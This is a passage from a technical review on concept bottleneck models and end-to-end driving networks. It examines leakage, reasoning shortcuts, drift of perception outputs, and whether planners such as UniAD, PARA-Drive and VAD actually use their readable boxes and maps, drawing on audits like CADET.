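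Shuffling removed the meaning of the label-free model's scores, but the scores still varied from image to image, and 892 of them are enough to identify the class. The model also rescales every score to the same spread, which magnifies small differences. Its decoder is trained only after the concept scores are fixed, so severe leakage does not require joint training. Park trained the concept and answer layers of the yes-or-no models together, and those models still performed at chance.

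A yes-or-no value can carry extra information only by being wrong. Restricting an interface to such values therefore turns most leakage into drift, which a comparison with human labels can detect. Some leakage remains in Park's models because they average their answers over many sampled sets of concepts, so the underlying probabilities still matter a little. But the decoder cannot magnify a difference between 97.00% and 97.03% the way the planner in the wet-road example did. When the concept list was complete, the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Ordinary bottlenecks identified bird species with 67.3% accuracy using yes-or-no concepts and 67.5% using continuous ones.

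The shuffled-label test requires retraining, so it shows what a design permits rather than what a particular finished model does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes a check that works on a finished model. It trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it, one using the model's scores for those concepts and the other using the human labels. If the scores predict the answer better, they contain information about it that the labels lack. An outsider could run this check with only recorded scores, labels and answers.

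### Wrong concepts behind right answers

Most of the models above learned from labels for every concept. A network trained without such labels can get the right answers from the wrong concepts, as happened with the network that read every even digit as 0. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

Addition also allows such shortcuts if the training examples include too few kinds of digit pairs. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits between 0 and 4, fixed arithmetic adds the readings, and training checks only the sum. The training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads a 2 as $a$, it must read a 3 as $5 - a$ and a 4 as $6 - a$. These readings all stay between 0 and 4 when $a$ is 2, 3 or 4, so the network can get every training sum right with $a = 3$ or $a = 4$ while misreading every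 2, 3 and 4.

| Digit in the image | Correct reading ($a = 2$) | Shortcut ($a = 3$) | Shortcut ($a = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three columns produce the right sum for every training pair, but for the new pair 3 + 4 they produce 7, 5 and 3. More images of the same four pairs would not distinguish between them. A label for the digit 2 would determine the values of all the digits, provided the network assigns the same value to every image of a 2. Adding the pair 3 + 3 would also determine them, because $2(5 - a) = 6$ only when $a = 2$.

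Likewise, more recordings of correct stops would not fix the car that treats pedestrians as red lights, but labels for pedestrians would, as would situations in which a pedestrian and a red light call for different actions. Unlike leakage, this kind of shortcut is easy to find by comparing the concepts with human labels, because the concepts themselves are wrong.

### When the concept list is incomplete

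Yes-or-no concepts work well when they cover everything the task needs. To test an incomplete list, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck then identified the species correctly only 47.6% of the time. A "hybrid" model, whose decoder also received 500 unnamed numbers computed from the image, reached 73.3%. The two models recognised the 22 attributes about equally well.

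A side channel this wide could easily become a bypass. In several models with leakage, including large hybrids, accuracy stayed flat or fell as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected the concepts, so the readable scores had little useful influence. The remedy was an additional loss, which for the hybrid model is

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{task}}(g(c, r(x)), y)$$

where $c$ holds the true concepts and $r(x)$ the unnamed numbers. The decoder thus practises answering with correct concepts in the places where a person would later enter them, while the unnamed numbers supply the rest. Hybrids trained this way improved when corrected. After several corrections, their accuracy exceeded what the independent model achieved with all 22 attributes correct.

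Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions. First, the extra part $R$ of the representation must contain nearly all the information in the image that is relevant to the answer but missing from the concepts, which means $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. Second, whatever a concept contributes to the answer must be in the part of the representation that an intervention overwrites. The loss above directly encourages only the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the second follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

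One experiment supports this explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, chose 22 of its internal numbers, and trained it with $L_{\text{int}}$, overwriting those numbers with the true attributes. After training, the network's own value for an attribute was higher for a bird with that attribute than for a bird without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An interface can therefore acquire some of its meaning from a decoder that learns to respond to true values, even without a loss on the interface itself.

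The improvement from $L_{\text{int}}$ also appeared on four other sets of images and concepts. It was limited on an animal dataset reduced to nine of its 85 attributes. In models where correcting a concept also overwrites the leaked information, accuracy at first dropped as people supplied correct values.

### Reconstructing a decision that the concepts do not settle

These results show that interventions can be useful despite leakage. They are weaker evidence that someone could explain a decision from its record. The hybrid model can give different species names to two photographs with the same 22 attributes, because their 500 unnamed numbers differ. Recording those numbers would let someone replay the decision exactly, but it wouldn't provide an explanation that a person could check.

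Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid's five largest decoder weights for each species with those of the independent model, to show that the hybrid uses concepts as a leak-free model does. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that two independent models share. But hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers often determine the answer.

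A more direct measure is available because the decoder is linear. The margin between the chosen species $y$ and the runner-up $y'$ is a sum, apart from a constant:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{named}} (W_{yj} - W_{y'j})\, z_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{unnamed}} (W_{yj} - W_{y'j})\, z_j$$

An auditor with access to the weights could compute the named and unnamed parts of each decision. The readable record largely explains a choice when the named part is large enough to settle it, but explains little when the unnamed part reverses it. The auditor could at least identify the reversed cases.

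A side channel also makes a correction harder to test. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct route from the image may carry a second copy of the concept a person is correcting. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ encourages the decoder to rely on the entered value over that copy, but higher average accuracy after corrections doesn't prove that it did so in a particular case.

Even the average can mislead for concept embedding models, a popular design. These models represent each concept with two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. On the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues found that the list for the true value carried more information about the answer than the other list. Accuracy may therefore rise after a correction partly because the correction selects the more informative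 list, regardless of what the concept means. The hybrid model avoids this problem because a correction to it writes only a 0 or a 1.

How much an incomplete record matters depends on what it omits. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A leaky model may pick up signs of spread and encode them in the score for tumour grade. Its recommendations would be better on average, but a doctor who corrects the grade could erase those signs and change the treatment for a reason unrelated to the grade. A model with yes-or-no concepts would recommend the wrong treatment more often, but anyone reading its list of concepts could see that it doesn't account for spread.

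## Driving stacks: do the perception outputs stay accurate?

A concept bottleneck computes its answer from readable scores. In jointly trained driving networks, the parts usually pass each other mostly internal features, which perception heads turn into boxes, maps and forecasts that a person can read. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network of this kind, UniAD, and argued that its perception should serve the final plan. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. Perception that serves the plan might become less accurate wherever accuracy doesn't improve the driving.

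### From camera images to a plan

UniAD's encoder combines images from six cameras around the car into BEV features, a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells centred on the car. Each cell is about half a metre across and holds 256 numbers that mean nothing to a person. Later modules extract information from the grid with queries, which are also lists of 256 numbers. One query might represent a nearby van and another a lane divider.

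| Module | What it receives | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | BEV features | 3D boxes, with an identity number for each road user |
| Mapping | BEV features | Lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area |
| Motion forecasting | Object queries, map queries, BEV features, object positions | Six possible paths for each road user over 6 seconds |
| Occupancy forecasting | Object and motion queries, BEV features, object positions | Which cells will be occupied over the next 2 seconds |
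| Planner | A query for the car itself, BEV features, a turn command, the occupancy forecast | The car's path for the next 3 seconds |

Few of these links carry anything a person can read. The forecasting modules receive each object's estimated position, and the occupancy forecast is used to move the finished plan away from cells predicted to be occupied, though not during training. People can inspect the drawn map and the forecast paths, but no later module receives them.

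Hu and colleagues train the network in two stages. The first lasts six epochs, or passes through the training data, and covers only tracking and mapping. The second lasts 20 epochs and covers everything:

$$L_1 = L_{\text{track}} + L_{\text{map}}$$

$$L_2 = L_{\text{track}} + L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{motion}} + L_{\text{occ}} + L_{\text{plan}}$$

All the terms except $L_{\text{plan}}$ are auxiliary losses, and the two perception losses keep their full weight in the second stage. To save memory, that stage also freezes the encoder that produces the BEV features. The planning loss can therefore change how the tracking module uses those features, but not the features. The perception outputs might drift further if the encoder were trained too.

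### Accuracy alone and together

Three scores, each running from 0 to 1, recur in these experiments:

- Mean average precision (mAP) averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall and over the classes of object.
- The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked.
- Average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA) penalises false detections, missed objects and identity switches, in which a tracked object's identity number changes.

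Hu and colleagues tested parts of UniAD on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The table compares single-task networks, a "naive" multi-task network whose separate heads share only features, and the full system. Map and occupancy scores measure how much the predicted and true areas overlap. Forecast error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths.

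| Score | One task alone | Naive multi-task | Full UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking (AMOTA) | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.358 |
| Lane overlap | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Drivable-area overlap | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| Forecast error | 0.815 m | 0.858 m | 0.728 m |
| Occupancy overlap, nearby | 60.5% | 55.9% | 62.3% |

Joint training left tracking and mapping about as accurate as before. Forecasts and occupancy predictions became less accurate in the naive network but more accurate in the full system, where the modules producing them could use the object queries.

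Comparing the full system with one that has every module except the planner shows the effect of planning more clearly. Adding the planner lowered AMOTA from 0.359 to 0.358 and lane overlap from 0.304 to 0.302. It raised the forecast error from 0.710 to 0.728 metres, or about 2.5%. These changes are small, and Hu and colleagues trained the networks for only eight epochs in the second stage.

### The same network before and after

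A more direct test for drift is to score one network at the end of each stage. *Divide and Merge* (Shen, Taş and colleagues, 2025) does this for UniAD and for SparseDrive, a network that represents the scene with queries alone, without the dense grid. The paper reports that UniAD normally trains on five-frame sequences in the first stage and three-frame sequences in the second, and that this drop in frames by itself lowers perception scores. Shen and colleagues used three frames in both stages to remove that effect.

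| Score | UniAD, stage 1 | UniAD, stage 2 | SparseDrive, stage 1 | SparseDrive, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.531 | 0.523 |
| mAP | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| AMOTA | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| Identity switches | 816 | 1,381 | 602 | 559 |
| Lane overlap | 0.293 | 0.312 | – | – |
| Map mAP | – | – | 0.562 | 0.549 |

With joint training, detection accuracy fell by about 1% and tracking accuracy by about 5% in both networks. UniAD's boxes were nearly as accurate as before, but their identity numbers became less reliable, which matters to someone following one car through a log. UniAD's map improved, so joint training can degrade some of a network's perception outputs while improving others.

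Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to queries having to hold both semantic information (what an object is and where its edges are) and motion information (how it moves). Tracking needs only enough motion information to find the object in the next frame, but forecasting needs enough to predict the next six seconds. On their account, the extra motion information takes up room in the query that recognition had been using.

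They support this explanation with SHAP values, which estimate how much each of a query's 256 numbers contributes to the object's predicted class. After UniAD's second training stage, fewer of the numbers contributed much. This fits the explanation, although a network could classify objects equally well with fewer numbers.

The DMAD redesign is a better test. It gives motion its own queries, which exchange only estimated coordinates with the object queries, so a readable link replaces a latent one. No gradient passes through this exchange, so the forecasting and planning losses cannot directly change the object queries. With this design, UniAD's tracking score went from 0.394 to 0.393 between training stages, and SparseDrive's went from 0.396 to 0.395.

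DMAD includes some simple forecasting in its first stage, so part of the motion learning happens before the first measurement. Separate queries alone were also not enough, since a version whose two sets of queries did not keep updating each other's coordinates scored 0.339, below the ordinary UniAD.

Hu and colleagues found no loss of tracking accuracy and Shen and colleagues found a clear one because their baselines differ. Their figures for the full UniAD are close, at 0.358 and 0.354, but Hu and colleagues' network with only tracking and mapping scored 0.355, while Shen and colleagues' first-stage network scored 0.374. Some of the fall from 0.374 might therefore come from the settings of the second stage rather than the added tasks. Running that stage with only the perception losses would show how much. DMAD also went through two stages without a comparable fall, which favours Shen and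 colleagues' explanation. But Shen and colleagues' second stage adds forecasting, occupancy and planning together, and Hu and colleagues' comparison with and without the planner suggests that planning causes little of the fall.

### Giving each task its own weights

In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) look for the interference in the network's weights instead of its queries. They train one copy of a network for each group of tasks. In each round, they assign each copy the unassigned weights with the largest gradients for its tasks, so no weight belongs to both. They then merge the copies, keeping only the largest weight changes.

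Most of their experiments involve robots moving through crowds, but they also applied the method to HiP-AD, a driving network that runs its tasks in parallel. One copy of the network learned detection, mapping, forecasting and depth, and the other learned planning. They tested the result on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark.

| HiP-AD | Ordinary joint training | Separate weights, then merged |
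|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.662 | 0.674 |
| NDS | 0.753 | 0.755 |
| Average position error | 0.167 m | 0.175 m |
| Driving score (out of 100) | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Detection improved slightly, but the boxes' positions became slightly less accurate. Both columns are for networks already trained on all the tasks, so the detection gain shows how much accuracy this method recovered, not how much joint training had reduced it.

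The evidence that tasks compete for weights is mixed. In the main crowd-navigation network, Seo and colleagues marked the half of the weights that changed most for prediction and the half that changed most for planning. Of the weights marked at least once, 39% were marked for both tasks. This is close to the 33% expected from two halves chosen at random, since a quarter of all weights would fall in both halves and three quarters in at least one. A more convincing experiment forced the tasks to share weights. Raising the overlap from 0% to 30% increased the planning error by 14% and the prediction error by 10%.

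### When the labels count for less, or are missing

The training loss for all of these networks still compared their perception outputs with human labels. Under that condition, the measured semantic drift was mild. Scores changed by a few percent, and some rose. Boxes still marked roughly where cars were, and no network showed drift like the doubled distances in the braking example.

None of these experiments varies the weight on the labels, so they don't show what happens when the labels are kept but count for less in training. The closest evidence comes from the concept bottlenecks. On a synthetic dataset, cutting the weight tenfold left every concept correct but made the model fail when people entered the true values. If driving networks behave similarly, the damage could fail to show up in detection scores alone.

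*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) goes further by removing the 3D labels. Its network, UAD, divides the surroundings into 90 sectors of 4 degrees each and predicts whether each sector contains an object. The training targets come from an existing detector that draws 2D boxes on the camera images. A 2D box gives a direction but no distance, so it projects onto the ground as a wedge. UAD still has an auxiliary loss, and the detector learned from images that people had labelled, but UAD's readable output shows only which directions contain an object.

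On nuScenes, UAD's planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.90 metres on average, compared with 1.03 for UniAD. With training only to imitate the driver, UAD's error was 3.18 metres. Adding the sector loss alone reduced it to 1.00, so perception training helped even with these crude targets. Adding a head that outputs ordinary 3D boxes, which a separate program could use to check for collisions, raised the planning error slightly to 0.93 metres and the collision rate from 0.19% to 0.25%. *PARA-Drive* (2024) likewise reports strong planning from BEV features alone, given suitable auxiliary tasks.

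These results are about the plans, so they don't show whether UAD's sector scores stay accurate. A network trained with no perception loss may have no readable perception output to check.

Good planning scores don't show that the perception outputs are accurate. Shen and colleagues list a planner called AD-MLP that receives only the car's own past motion and no camera images, yet has an average error of 0.22 metres, against 0.78 for their UniAD. The car goes straight in 5,309 of the 6,019 nuScenes test samples, so extrapolating its motion is often enough. The simulator results have a similar problem. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, UniAD had an mAP of 0.13 and another network, VAD, had 0.51, but their driving scores were almost equal, at 53.4 and 52.4.

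### Which objects the network gets wrong

An average score also doesn't show which objects a network misses. Suppose that one object in ten matters to the plan, and that a network initially finds 80% of all objects. After joint training, it finds 95% of those that matter and 75% of the rest. Another network ends up finding 50% of those that matter and 80% of the rest. Both now find 77% of all objects, but the first car is probably safer than before and the second is more dangerous.

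A realistic proportion of relevant objects is one in ten. *SToRe3D* (2026), a method for faster detection, counts an object as relevant if its likely path over the next five seconds comes within about 1.2 metres of the car's own. About three objects per frame on nuScenes meet this criterion. mAP and NDS give these objects no extra weight, so *SToRe3D* reports separate scores for them.

Joint training may favour the relevant objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, filtered a detector's output by relevance as well as by confidence. This reduced the risk of missing relevant objects and led to better trajectories. A planning loss might teach a network to filter in a similar way, and its log would then omit many objects that were there. The plan might be no worse, but an investigator could no longer use the log to establish what was on the road,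 and a new planner with a different route might need the missing objects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, build this kind of focus into their network, VeteranAD, which gathers features along the paths the car might take. Replacing this with ordinary attention lowered its driving score from 90.2 to 87.5 out of 100. But VeteranAD decodes its boxes before this step and trains them against labels, so the features that reach the planner could be selective while the boxes remain complete. The published results are planning scores, which don't measure whether the boxes are complete.

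Errors on relevant objects also occur without joint training. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) tested a standalone detector by requiring more precise positions for objects to which the plan was more sensitive. The detector's score fell, so some of its errors were likely to affect planning. A study of joint training would need to apply such a test before and after the second stage. The closest available figures are Shen and colleagues' map scores for SparseDrive, in which accuracy fell by 7.3% for pedestrian crossings, which are relevant to driving, and rose by 1.4% for road boundaries.

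Hu and colleagues show one scene in which UniAD's tracking module missed two vehicles that mattered. It failed to detect a vehicle speeding towards an intersection in one frame and a stationary car in two frames. The planner still gave high attention weights to both vehicles' locations. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, because the planner may recover from a detection error. It is a problem for an auditor, because the log would contain no box for a vehicle that the self-driving car may have been responding to.

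## Driving stacks: does the planner use the perception outputs?

If UniAD's planner did respond to vehicles that its tracking module had missed, the information reached it by another route. *PARA-Drive* tested which routes mattered by rebuilding UniAD so that any link between two modules could be removed, then retraining the network and measuring its planning error on nuScenes. This error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds.

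### Cutting the links between modules

| Network | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, retrained | 0.83 m | 0.40% |
| No link from map to forecasts | 0.75 m | 0.30% |
| No occupancy correction of the plan | 0.74 m | 0.16% |
| Neither link (the baseline) | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| Baseline without motion queries for the planner | 0.57 m | 0.20% |
| Baseline plus the drawn map for the planner | 0.56 m | 0.12% |
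| Baseline plus the occupancy map for the planner | 0.52 m | 0.14% |

Removing two of UniAD's links improved its plans. One passed noisy lane queries to the forecasting module. The other used occupancy predictions to correct the finished plan, which often produced zigzag paths near several objects.

That correction was the only step where a readable output acted directly on UniAD's plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the correction lowered the rate of collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate at which plans crossed the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%.

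The baseline's planner still received the BEV features and the latent queries from the forecasting module. Without those queries, it had only the BEV features and a turn command, and its error rose by 4 centimetres. Adding the drawn map or the occupancy map to the baseline changed the error by at most 3 centimetres. The perception heads compute their outputs from the BEV features, so a planner that has those features gains little from also receiving the outputs.

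### Boxes against latent queries

To compare the other routes, the researchers removed the planner's BEV features and gave it one module's output at a time, either in readable form or as the underlying latent queries. With the turn command alone, the planning error was 4.66 metres.

| Module that informs the planner | Readable output | Latent queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasting | 1.10 m (bounding boxes) | 0.54 m |
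| Mapping | 1.59 m (drawn map) | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy forecasting | 3.26 m (occupancy map) | 0.78 m |

The latent queries gave better plans in every row. Replacing them with boxes doubled the error and raised the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.97%. A motion query can hold much more than the position, size and heading recorded in a box. The forecasting module builds the query by attending to the whole BEV grid, so the query may also describe the road.

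This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to readable outputs. A planner that receives only boxes has no information about where the road goes, and one that receives only a map has none about other cars. None of these planners received the boxes, the map and the occupancy forecast together. The results still explain why engineers who want the best plan prefer latent links, and training a network on the final plan favors latent links for the same reason.

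### Accurate boxes with no effect on the plan

The final PARA-Drive network runs its mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning heads in parallel. All of them read the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, and the planner receives nothing from the other heads. An operator can therefore switch off the perception heads while the car is driving without changing the plan, and the network then runs 2.8 times as fast as UniAD. Its planning error is 0.56 metres. With the same image encoder, PARA-Drive's perception is about as accurate as UniAD's, with an mAP of 0.37 against UniAD's 0.38 and a lane overlap of 0.33 against UniAD's 0.30.

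PARA-Drive is a clear case of bypass rather than semantic drift. Its boxes match human labels about as well as UniAD's do, but changing them by hand cannot change the plan because the planner does not use them.

A wrong box might still help explain a collision, since a defect in the BEV features could have caused both the wrong box and the bad plan. But the planner may also have decoded the object's position correctly from the same features that the box head decoded incorrectly.

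*PARA-Drive* suggests running the perception heads when people need their outputs for a display or a safety check. If a separate program compared each plan with the detected boxes and braked when the two conflicted, the boxes would affect how the car drives, but only when the program rejected a plan.

### What the perception heads contribute in training

The heads matter much more during training than at deployment, because their auxiliary losses shape the BEV features that the planner uses. The researchers retrained the network, removing one head at a time, with a planner whose only inputs were the BEV features and the command.

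| Heads present in training | Planning error | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Wrong-lane rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy forecasting | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No motion forecasting | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Without the mapping head, the two usual scores improved slightly, but the car left its lane more than twice as often. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their own simple planner. Adding a mapping task raised its error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres but cut its rate of kerb collisions from 4.26% to 2.60%.

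Later work suggests that planners can also get good features without the heads. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that a planner can do about as well without perception losses if training aligns its features with those of a suitable general-purpose vision model. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) kept only an object detector because the other heads did not clearly help in early simulator tests and slowed the system down. If developers keep heads only for their effect on the plan, future logs may contain fewer readable outputs.

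### Planning with the cameras blanked

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether any camera information reached the planner in VAD, a driving network. The planner also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, together known as its ego status. The researchers corrupted one input at a time without retraining the network.

| Change to the input | Detection score (NDS) | Planning error |
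|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.37 m |
| Simulated rain on the images | 0.291 | 0.45 m |
| Blank images | 0 | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 0.455 | 3.19 m |
| Reported speed set to zero | 0.455 | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing and planned almost as well as before. With a false speed, it detected everything as usual and planned badly. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the test, because most of nuScenes is straight driving. Their own network without any camera input had an error of 0.35 metres. Blanking the images did some harm that the average error hardly registered, raising the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. (These errors look smaller than PARA-Drive's partly because the two groups average over time differently. Changing the averaging alone moves VAD's error from 0.72 to 1.22 metres.)

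*PARA-Drive* uses harder scenes and a stricter test to challenge the claim that ego status is enough. It compares its network with AD-MLP, the planner without cameras from the previous section. Over all of nuScenes, both had an error of 0.56 metres, but AD-MLP's plans left the road ten times as often (1.21% against 0.12%). The researchers then selected 686 frames in which the car turned or changed lanes, and gave PARA-Drive the ego status too. On those frames, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, against 0.05% for PARA-Drive.

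So a planner can benefit from the cameras even when standard scores don't show it. This doesn't show that the planner uses the readable outputs, because PARA-Drive's planner gets its camera information from the BEV features.

The imbalance persists in newer models. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that also writes out its reasoning. On 120 clips that excluded straight-line cruising, removing the car's past motion from the model's input changed the planned speed profile about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. On another 120 clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual events, it changed the profile about twelve times as much. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering than on speed.

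### Auditing one object at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a trained planner by removing one object at a time to find which ones affected a particular plan, which blanking every camera cannot show. The aim is to detect spurious influences, such as a roadside object that the planner brakes for only because human drivers often happened to brake near it. The method needs no retraining, so it can audit a planner that is already in use. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such influences by training the planner with interventions on its queries.

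The audit starts with influence. If $f(Q, e)$ is the plan computed from the object queries $Q$ and ego status $e$, the influence of object $i$ is the change in the plan when its query is removed:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f(Q_{\setminus i}, e) \rVert_2$$

Dividing by the largest influence in the scene gives $\tilde{I}_i$, between 0 and 1. A large value is no sign of error, because a planner should depend heavily on a car braking in front of it. CADET therefore also estimates whether the object could physically matter:

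$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi_i$ measures how far the object and its expected motion overlap the car's path, $\tau_i$ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the class of object, which is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The final score is high when the planner relies on something implausible:

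$$\text{score}_i = \tilde{I}_i \, (1 - \rho_i)$$

CADET sets the score to 0 when $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6 and flags scores above 0.5. Another factor, which accounts for influence that varies with weather or location, had no effect in the benchmark below.

Real recordings don't show which influences on a planner are spurious, so Guo and colleagues wrote a simple planner with known flaws. It brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. The last column applies the formula to the average values for each kind of object in 400 artificial scenes.

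| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard, all weather | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

CADET found the planted habits with an $F_1$ of 0.92. Influence alone scored 0.50 because it also flagged real hazards, and plausibility alone scored 0.31 because it flagged every harmless tree. However, the benchmark suits the method because its planner brakes for objects in its path with a short time to collision, and $\rho$ defines relevance in almost the same way.

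Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 object queries. Removing a physically relevant object produced an average relative change in the plan of 0.046, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant object, a ratio of about 9.5. SparseDrive's planner therefore uses its object queries, and mostly the right ones. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant object.

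This last result looks worse than it is, because it compares the most influential of about 40 irrelevant objects per frame with an average relevant one. But removing all the irrelevant objects together lowered a stability score from 1 to 0.89, so many small influences may add up even when no single object stands out.

Hiding the flagged objects from SparseDrive raised its planning error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that this error is a poor measure of what a planner relies on, which fits the results with blank images. Alternatively, some flagged objects may have been useful. For example, a queue in the next lane can't hit the car, but it may indicate a red light ahead.

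The audit calculates its physics from the network's own boxes, speeds, classes and confidence values, so it inherits their errors. If perception misses a pedestrian, there is no query to remove. The audit can also misjudge a correctly located object when the detector's confidence is low. Suppose the planner depends most on a real car in the lane, which the detector reports with a confidence of 0.3. With a class weight of 1, the car's plausibility is at most 0.3 and its score at least 0.7, so CADET flags a real hazard as spurious. Random noise in positions, speeds and confidence hardly affected the benchmark results ($F_1$ was still 0.90), but that test did not cover missing objects.

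Removing objects one at a time can miss relevant ones even when perception is perfect. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car must stop for either of them, so removing only one doesn't change what the car does, and both seem irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) criticises removal-based measures for missing relevant objects and uses a different kind of counterfactual.

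### Giving the readable outputs to another planner

The readable outputs might be good enough to drive with even if the network's own planner makes little use of them. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception fixed and replaced its planner with sixteen hand-written ones. These planners received the tracked objects, their forecast paths, the occupancy forecast and the drivable area, all readable by a person, plus the car's own motion and a turn command. The PARA-Drive comparison did not include this combination.

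In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best hand-written planner hit it 13 times. In one of these scenarios, UniAD detected the car 20 metres ahead, but its planner drove on and hit the car four seconds later.

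UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 of these, so Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. The inference is reasonable, although the two cars' cameras recorded different images once their paths diverged. The other 151 crashes were not necessarily caused by perception errors.

The experiment also tests for semantic drift, which made the replacement planner fail in the braking example. Look's planners treat UniAD's boxes as positions in metres, and the best of them drive better than UniAD's own learned planner, so the boxes had kept their meaning well enough to use.

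*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) swapped the inputs of two learned planners. PLUTO, which normally receives exact object positions and maps from the simulator, scored 64.7 out of 100 with that information and 61.4 with features from VAD's perception. Giving VAD the exact information raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8, while changing the design and training of its planner instead raised it to 56.4. An auditor who blamed perception for bad driving in a network like this would often be wrong.

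Some designs avoid the problem by connecting the planner to perception only through the readable outputs. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses a planner that reads a list of objects, so researchers can move, add or delete an object and observe the new plan. This intervention changes the readable interface itself, whereas CADET changes the latent query behind a box. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) keeps the latent links and uses the perception outputs to create extra training signals for the plan. This encourages the plan to agree with the perception outputs, but it can agree with them even if the planner doesn't read them.

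### What the planner reads instead

If the planner relies on latent features, an auditor needs to know what those features contain. One approach is to look at where the planner attends in the BEV grid, as Hu and colleagues did for the vehicles that UniAD missed. Results from Holtz and colleagues are a reason to use this approach cautiously, because their planner's attention often jumped to distant or hidden patches of ground. In one scene, it focused strongly on a red light that the car then ran.

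Holtz and colleagues got better evidence from interventions. When they hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side, without retraining, the share of simulated routes driven successfully rose from 36% to 41%, so the planner had been using those cells and driving worse as a result. Retraining with the remaining cells merged into coarser patches raised the share to 57%. The error against recorded driving barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the original planner had memorised landmarks from its training routes.

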